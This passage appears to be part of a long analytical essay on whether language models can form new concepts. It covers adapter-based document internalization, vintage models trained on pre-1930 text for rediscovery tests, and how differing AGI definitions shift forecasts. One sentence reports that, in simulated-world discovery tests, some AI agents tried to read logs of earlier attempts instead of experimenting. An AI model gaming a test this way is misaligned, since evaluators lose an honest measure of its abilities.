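The usual way to find a suitable adapter is context distillation. One copy of the model answers questions with the document in its prompt. A second copy answers without it, and training adjusts the second copy's adapter until the answers match. On one set of reading questions, this took over 100 seconds per document. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a separate network on millions of examples to predict the finished adapter, which it does in less than a second.

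On that set of questions, the adapted model scored 82.5% as high as it did when it could see the passage. In another test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long document. The model could normally process only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but with the adapter it recalled the number almost perfectly from documents of up to 40,000 tokens. A text-only model classified photographs into ten types with 75% accuracy, using an adapter made from another model's processing of the pictures.

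*Internalizer* (2026) reports a similar method on a much larger model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. A document of up to 4,096 tokens was written into the model's weights through an adapter. Given the true preceding text, the model then predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points better than without the adapter.

Byrnes called the Sakana work "cool ideas" but didn't accept it as real continual learning. For that, he says, a system must acquire new ways of thinking as well as new information, keep building on them without an obvious limit, and work out things nobody has shown it. Recalling a number or a passage doesn't meet that standard.

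Doc-to-LoRA is also limited by its training target, which is for the adapter to make the model behave as if the document were in its prompt. If a model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its prompt, it still won't understand the textbook with an adapter that matches this behaviour perfectly, though it will run faster and use less memory.

The limit matters less if a developer repeats the process. A model could study the first chapter, work through problems, store what it learned in its weights and start the second chapter from there. Each round would need only a small step in understanding. Commenters suggested several versions of this loop, including some with larger adapters or retraining on text the model had written about its new knowledge.

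Byrnes said that if such a loop worked, the learning would come from the program that updates the weights, not from imitation. This is consistent with the argument about imitation but undercuts much of its practical conclusion, since users wouldn't care which part of the system did the learning. Byrnes also holds the stronger view that a closed group of LLMs couldn't invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. When a commenter pointed to recent success in mathematics, he noted that it had relied on a proof checker and left the question open for now. This stronger view needs separate evidence, because the argument about fixed weights doesn't apply to a system whose weights change.

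### Testing models on a past discovery

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test doesn't depend on a theory of how LLMs work. It applies Hassabis's wider view that an AGI should produce its own hypotheses. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), summarizes a *Nature* report on the proposal and early attempts to run the test.

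David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues published rules for a similar "Einstein Test" in May 2026:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure.
2. Experts choose a past breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, and assemble everything people knew before it, with nothing from afterwards.
3. Testers give the system the problem that scientists of the time faced. For special relativity, they might ask it to explain the behaviour of light.
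4. The system can request experiments. The testers supply the results if scientists could have obtained them at the time. If not, the system can design its own experiment.
5. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

The fourth rule helps show whether a system failed because it cannot invent or because it had no laboratory. Benrimoh and colleagues leave it to historians of science, AI researchers and specialists in each field to decide how many breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce, and how much time and computing power it could use.

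### Models that stop in 1900, 1913 and 1930

Several groups have built "vintage" models, trained only on old text, although none has followed all these rules. Trip Venturella trained Mr. Chatterbox on the smallest collection of text among these models, 28,035 Victorian books (Willison, 2026, *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*). Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built a model whose training text ends in 1900 (*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model card for one version). *History LLMs* describes a family of models whose training text ends in 1913. The largest project is talkie, whose training text runs through the end of 1930 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

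| Model | Text ends | Tokens of old text | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 2.9 billion | – |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 22 billion | – |
| *History LLMs* | 1913 | 80 billion | 4 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion |

Hla's experiment is the closest to the one Hassabis proposed. After the main training on pre-1900 text, Hla trained the model further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to explain why nineteenth-century physics couldn't account for certain observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla wanted to see whether the model would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity.

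The model mostly failed. 张 reports that it produced plausible language about physics without showing an understanding of how the phenomena were related. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets of energy, but it didn't develop this further. One such answer is weak evidence that the model formed a new concept, because a researcher who reads enough answers will find some that resemble the right one, and only someone who knows modern physics can pick them out.

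talkie's cut-off is too late for relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest testing vintage models on later inventions instead, such as the helicopter in Sikorsky's 1935 patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They have already tried something closer to Byrnes's thought experiment. They showed talkie examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write others. Its training text was supposed to contain nothing about digital computers, so it had to learn from the prompt with fixed weights.

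Given 100 attempts at each problem, the vintage models solved far fewer than similar models trained on the web. All their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. One prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward, so that "a" becomes "f". The model talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

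Levine and colleagues reasonably think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the idea of undoing an operation was familiar long before 1930, so only the notation was new to the model. Byrnes would expect an LLM to manage this much. His prediction is about building on a whole subject, and a few example programs cover much less than a textbook. The vintage models improve slowly on the test as they get larger.

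### Keeping the future out of the training text

Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for combinations of words typical of later periods, but it missed some later text. An earlier version of talkie described laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed after becoming president in 1933, and the final version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when a scanned book from 1890 has a modern introduction, as some may, or when a library catalogue gives the wrong date.

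Most later knowledge seems to be missing. Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions were worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. But a discovery test needs stricter filtering of the training text, because a single encyclopedia article on relativity could reveal the answer.

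Modern knowledge can also enter a model after pretraining. To train talkie to hold conversations, Levine and colleagues used material such as old etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but they also had a current Claude model grade its answers. After this training, an earlier version answered in lists, like a modern web article. That change was in style, but a grader trained on modern physics could also reward a model for moving towards relativity.

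Prompts can also contain hindsight. In 1900 physicists had many unexplained observations and didn't know which ones would overturn their theories. Hla's training used some of the observations that later did. He also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the accelerating box. In Zahavy's account, Einstein made the "jump" to general relativity through this thought experiment, so a model that started with it would have skipped the hardest part.

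### What a small model's failure proves

Hla's model failed even with this help, apparently at the part of the work that Zahavy concedes a modern LLM could plausibly do. The failure is therefore better evidence that this model was weak than that models in general cannot form concepts.

Old text is scarce, and much of it is in poor condition. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Newer transcription programs make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts. talkie's training text is also almost entirely in English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he was reading published in German.

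*Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent the past. talkie did best when the researchers measured the probabilities it assigned to answers, as expected of a model trained on old text. But when models had to write their answers, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions. A small modern model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 25.5, a version ten times larger scored 50.2, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. A model this weak on knowledge of the past is unlikely to revolutionize physics, even if LLMs in general can form new concepts.

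Thousands of physicists had access to the knowledge of 1911, and only Einstein arrived at general relativity by 1915. A model that fails to do the same in one run has done no worse than nearly all of them. A fairer test would use many discoveries, including modest ones that several people made independently.

Later projects haven't yet removed these problems. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another model whose training text ends shortly before general relativity. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That would be a large improvement, but GPT-3.5 was far weaker than the systems now proving theorems, so a failure at that level would still be weak evidence about what those systems can do.

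### Experiments without old text

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by giving modern models disguised versions of past discoveries. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark results as puzzles without the technical vocabulary and ask models to rediscover the solutions. The risk is that a model recognizes the discovery anyway.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a model's answers can depend on recognizing the theories it is given. The researchers gave an open model with 20 billion weights two rival explanations and asked which was the reinterpretation of the existing theory. One pair was Einstein's account of moving bodies and Lorentz's earlier one, which relied on an invisible medium called the ether. In some trials they gave the real names, and in others they renamed everything, with or without figures for how well each explanation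 fitted the data.

| Pair of explanations | Real names | Renamed, with fit | Renamed, without fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein or Lorentz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| **All trials** | **87%** | **48%** | **53%** |

Guessing would average 50%. Without the names, the model could identify only Einstein's explanation, because it recognized a distinctive formula from relativity, (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), even with different symbols. Excluding the pair with Einstein's explanation, it was right in only 17 of the 48 renamed trials that included the fit figures. So renaming can fail to hide a famous discovery, and a model's success on named examples may come largely from having read the history. The test used one fairly small model and asked it to recognize a new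 idea rather than produce one.

Another approach is to invent what the AI has to discover. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, puts AI agents in simulated worlds whose hidden rules they have to work out by experiment. No training text contains the rules, but in early runs some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. These tests withhold facts better than they withhold concepts, since an agent may be able to describe an invented world with the physics and mathematics it already knows.

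Another experiment tested whether a network that predicts well has found the underlying idea. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. Zhang reports that the model learned from the data but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system instead of one law for all of them. The model learned from orbits, not human text, so the result isn't direct evidence about LLMs, but it does show that a model can learn useful patterns without forming the concept that would unify them.

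Mullainathan regards the AI disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture as a real conceptual advance, because the model introduced some small new abstractions while combining ideas from the literature. OpenAI's own Sébastien Bubeck was less generous, saying that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. They may disagree mostly about how large an abstraction has to be to count.

The linear algebra experiment would test larger models than historical cut-offs can, because it would remove only one subject from modern text. When Byrnes described it, he said that nobody had done it. Filtering would be difficult, since linear algebra is also used in statistics, computer graphics and physics. If one in a thousand of ten billion documents used linear algebra, a filter that caught 99% of them would still leave 100,000, probably enough to teach a model the basics. A less widely used subject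 would be easier to remove.

Researchers could then give the model a textbook and compare three ways of studying it. One copy would have only the prompt, another could also write long notes, and a third would update its weights after each chapter. Byrnes would be right that new concepts have to get into the weights if only the third copy could solve problems beyond the book, and wrong if the second did equally well.

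## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Whether LLMs can form new concepts matters much more to a forecast of AGI if the definition requires new concepts. Published dates for AGI and similar milestones range from 2027 to 2116, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

### Two wordings of nearly the same milestone

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

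| Milestone | Year with a 50% chance, 2022 survey | Year with a 50% chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

The researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

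Grace and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that people may think of physical work, or of employers adopting the machines, only when a question mentions occupations. The order of the questions may matter too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science. Having just thought about work that involves invention may have made full automation seem further away, even though both wordings include such work.

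Even the form of the answer changed the forecasts. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. That is reasonable if the two questions describe the same event, but the resulting date would not match the answers to either question.

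### The newest expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at prediction. Its survey of April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

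- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

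The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50% in the year by which 62.5% of the remaining cases have happened, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Experts put 75% of those cases before 2065, so the year is roughly 2057. This is approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

The combiner, which never adds a new kind of idea, could meet this definition. The definition covers research mathematicians, but it lets a system fail at up to 10% of the tasks in each occupation. Mathematicians also teach, review papers and apply known techniques, so the combiner qualifies if fewer than a tenth of their tasks need a new kind of idea.

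Other forecasts are harder to interpret. The 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich marks his own predictions, and scored the previous year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. But he will have to choose a definition before he can mark this one, and by then he will know which definitions make the prediction come true.

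### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about AGI, both with detailed criteria. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system that can:

- pass a fairly simple typed Turing test
- get at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a word refers to (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", what is too big?)
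- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, having had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

The stricter question's Turing test lasts two hours. The judges try to expose the machine, and participants can exchange text, images and audio, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, Manifold. The system must also answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and, given a suitable robot body, assemble a detailed model Ferrari by following the instructions.

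| | Weak AGI | Stricter AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Median, autumn 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Median, second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Middle half of forecasts, second half of 2026 | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

In about a year, the gap between the two medians on Metaculus shrank from more than five and a half years to just over three. Nearly all of the change came from the stricter question. The weak question's median has moved back and forth, and earlier in 2026 it was June 2028.

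Forecasters still put weak AGI a year away when LLMs were already proving theorems, partly because the criteria limit how many SAT exams can be in the training data. A model trained on the web has probably seen more than ten, and outsiders can't check. Somebody also has to demonstrate one system meeting all the criteria, and developers have little reason to spend time on an Atari game from 1984. The date is therefore partly a forecast of when someone will run the tests.

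No criterion in either question requires a new kind of idea. The combiner could pass the weak tests if its developers kept SAT exams out of its library, and the stricter ones if it had a good enough robot. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the same worry, that "a rigid model" unable to create new capabilities for itself might count. Traders gave a 76% chance that the question would turn out too weak, but the market was tiny, and its creator decides the outcome by judging whether the winning system deserves to be called AGI.

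### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus, a critic of LLMs, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, made a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They chose ten tasks, and the AGI Society notes that they counted success at eight as strong evidence of generality, the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited the tasks again in September 2026 in reply to Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

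Seven of the tasks require skill and reliability, such as following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, learning the basics of a new video game within hours, and turning published proofs into a form a computer can check. The other three are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making paradigm-shifting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

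The combiner could manage the first seven tasks, though one of them, writing a 10,000-line program, doesn't count if the system only glued existing libraries together. To reach eight, the combiner would need to write a prizewinning book or screenplay. Boden's example from Shakespeare shows that writers can do superb work by combining familiar ideas, so the combiner could probably win the bet for Brundage without making a paradigm-shifting discovery.

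### What Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree about

Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. In the 2025 debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, Demski was willing to call existing LLMs AGI because they are much more general than earlier programs. Benson-Tilsen objected that this was half of what they were arguing about. Demski therefore gave forecasts for a more specific target, a strongly superhuman AI that could improve itself.

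Demski began with a 50% to 60% chance of this by about 2030 and ended at about 30%. Benson-Tilsen thought that the work AI companies were doing had less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030, and later gave a personal estimate of 0.5% to 1%. Their forecasts were still very far apart even though they roughly agreed on what they were predicting.

They disagreed about whether models were becoming more creative, and about whether AI needs creativity to speed up AI research. A simple calculation can separate the two disagreements. Suppose that AI takes off by 2030 if models become creative in time or if creativity is unnecessary, and that the two are independent. Two people might both think there is a 10% chance that models become creative in time. One is 90% sure that creativity is necessary, so the chance of a takeoff is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The other is only 60% sure, which gives 1 −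 0.6 × 0.9, or 46%. The second forecast is more than twice the first only because the two people disagree about how likely it is that creativity is necessary.

### Whether models are becoming more creative

Demski thought that models were already slightly creative and expected them to improve. He compared progress to water that had been rising exponentially behind a dam and was now high enough that it might overflow. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water came from another dam upstream, which was now fully open, meaning that LLMs had improved quickly by absorbing what people had written, which developers could do only once.

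Benson-Tilsen thought general intelligence probably requires several ideas that nobody has had yet. On this view, AI can keep improving without them, but not enough to become generally intelligent. If we don't know how many ideas are missing, we should spread our forecasts over many decades. Demski agreed that some ideas were missing but expected them to be easier to find than Benson-Tilsen did. AI companies had already made two large changes to how they trained models, first by using human feedback and then by using automatically graded problems, and he saw no reason they would stop making such changes.

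Demski also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models on about as much language as a person learns from. The models reached the level of GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Benson-Tilsen took this as a sign of how much worse these models were than current ones. Demski had once expected even GPT-2's level to be impossible with so little text, so he thought the inefficiency of LLMs might not be permanent.

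Events since then have favoured Demski somewhat. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more inventive than sceptics of LLMs would have led people to expect. But Benson-Tilsen also listed things that LLMs probably wouldn't do within a few years: devise many mathematical concepts as interesting as people's on their own, do insightful science on their own, or match the LLMs of 2025 with 1/300 of the training data. The mathematical results of 2026 come closest, but people chose most of the problems, and the results produced only one or two reusable ideas, not many.

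### Whether large effects require new ideas

Demski's forecast depends less on creative models than it first appears. His final estimate was a 30% chance of strongly superhuman AI by July 2030, but he gave no more than 10% if developers only kept increasing the computing power used in training. Most of the 30% therefore comes from new methods, which he expected people to find faster with AI's help.

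He argues that AI research has a huge backlog of untested ideas. A professor might have a vision that takes several generations of graduate students 30 years to implement. If AI cut this to a few weeks, people could try every idea in the literature and combine the ones that worked. The AI would only need to search and combine correctly, as the combiner does, and people could supply any creativity needed.

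Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up research this way but doubted that it would more than double the pace. Most researchers never have the kind of ideas that are missing, and ten times as much free time doesn't produce ten times as many of them.

This disagreement depends on how much research time goes to having ideas and how much AI speeds up everything else. If ideas take a share *i* of the time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (*i* + (1 − *i*)/*s*) times faster.

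| Share of time spent on ideas | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Benson-Tilsen's limit of two is right if coming up with ideas takes at least half the time. Demski could reply that this share isn't fixed, because researchers who can test an idea the same day learn sooner which ideas are bad and think of better ones. Experiments can also be a bottleneck, since a large training run takes months however quickly AI writes its code.

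The best recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the unusually good results of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. We would expect this from the table if writing code had never been the main limit on research.

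The following month, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, had called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible. AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress stays on trend, if each advance takes more work than the last. Or the situation may have changed within weeks. The October report deserves more weight because it gives figures, whereas an executive in an interview has reason to make the company's methods sound powerful. But the report covers only one company and is already a little old for a fast-moving field.

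Neither statement settles whether a faster search through existing ideas would be enough. In the August study, AI agents beat experienced researchers at reducing measurable faults in small models. This result supports Demski's view, because the agents only had to try things and watch a score. Models' poor record at judging research proposals supports Benson-Tilsen's. An uncreative AI could speed up progress a lot if progress depends mainly on trying many ideas cheaply, but today's models would help much less if it depends on knowing which expensive experiment to run.

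AI can also have large effects without speeding up research. Benson-Tilsen wouldn't have been very surprised if LLMs had soon replaced people in some customer-service jobs. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 70% chance, on average, that AI's impact would be at least comparable to electricity's by 2040. Their median date for AGI is a decade later, so many of them evidently expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition.

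### Why the dispute has sharpened

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to a destination whose vagueness matters little from far away but a great deal on arrival. Someone flying from Tokyo to London can set out without knowing whether "London" means the airport, the suburbs or a particular street, but needs to know after landing.

When researchers expected AGI in the 2060s, a difference of a few years between the forecasts for two definitions was much smaller than the uncertainty in either forecast. In September 2026, people wanted to know whether a particular model, Astra, was AGI, and they couldn't settle that with a vague definition. *State of AI*'s prediction and the Marcus–Brundage bet must also be judged by the end of 2027, but only the bet has criteria set in advance.

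### Forecasting abilities or effects instead

Forecasters can predict specific abilities or effects instead of AGI, so that people can check the predictions without agreeing on what general intelligence is. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of such forecasts and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90bn by the end of 2026, but their annualised revenue had reached $100bn by July. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

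Forecasters learn from results like these. Todd realized he had put too little weight on the faster trend that began in 2024, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Forecasters can't learn much from a forecast like "AGI 2027" if its supporters and critics each judge it by their own definition.

But accurate short-term forecasts may reveal little about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate, and that people who expected human-level AI soon predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it much later.

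Definitions based on economic effects have a different drawback, because those effects also depend on prices, laws and how quickly employers change. An AI could have an ability for years before it affected GDP. We also can't tell from a large effect what kind of system caused it, since a system that only recombines known solutions might transform the economy as much as one with ideas of its own.

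The tasks that are easiest to score may be the least informative about general intelligence. When Demski asked for a benchmark that would test the claims about creativity, Benson-Tilsen answered that benchmark tasks tend to be short, similar to one another and easy to score.

A specific milestone can be misleading, as forecasts about mathematics show. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in 2050. That was three years after the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task. A December 2024 survey that Todd cites gave a median of about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

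In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Claude's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. The best AI systems still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index at that time, so anyone who had treated solving one of the seven problems as a stand-in for AGI would have wrongly concluded that machines could do nearly everything else.
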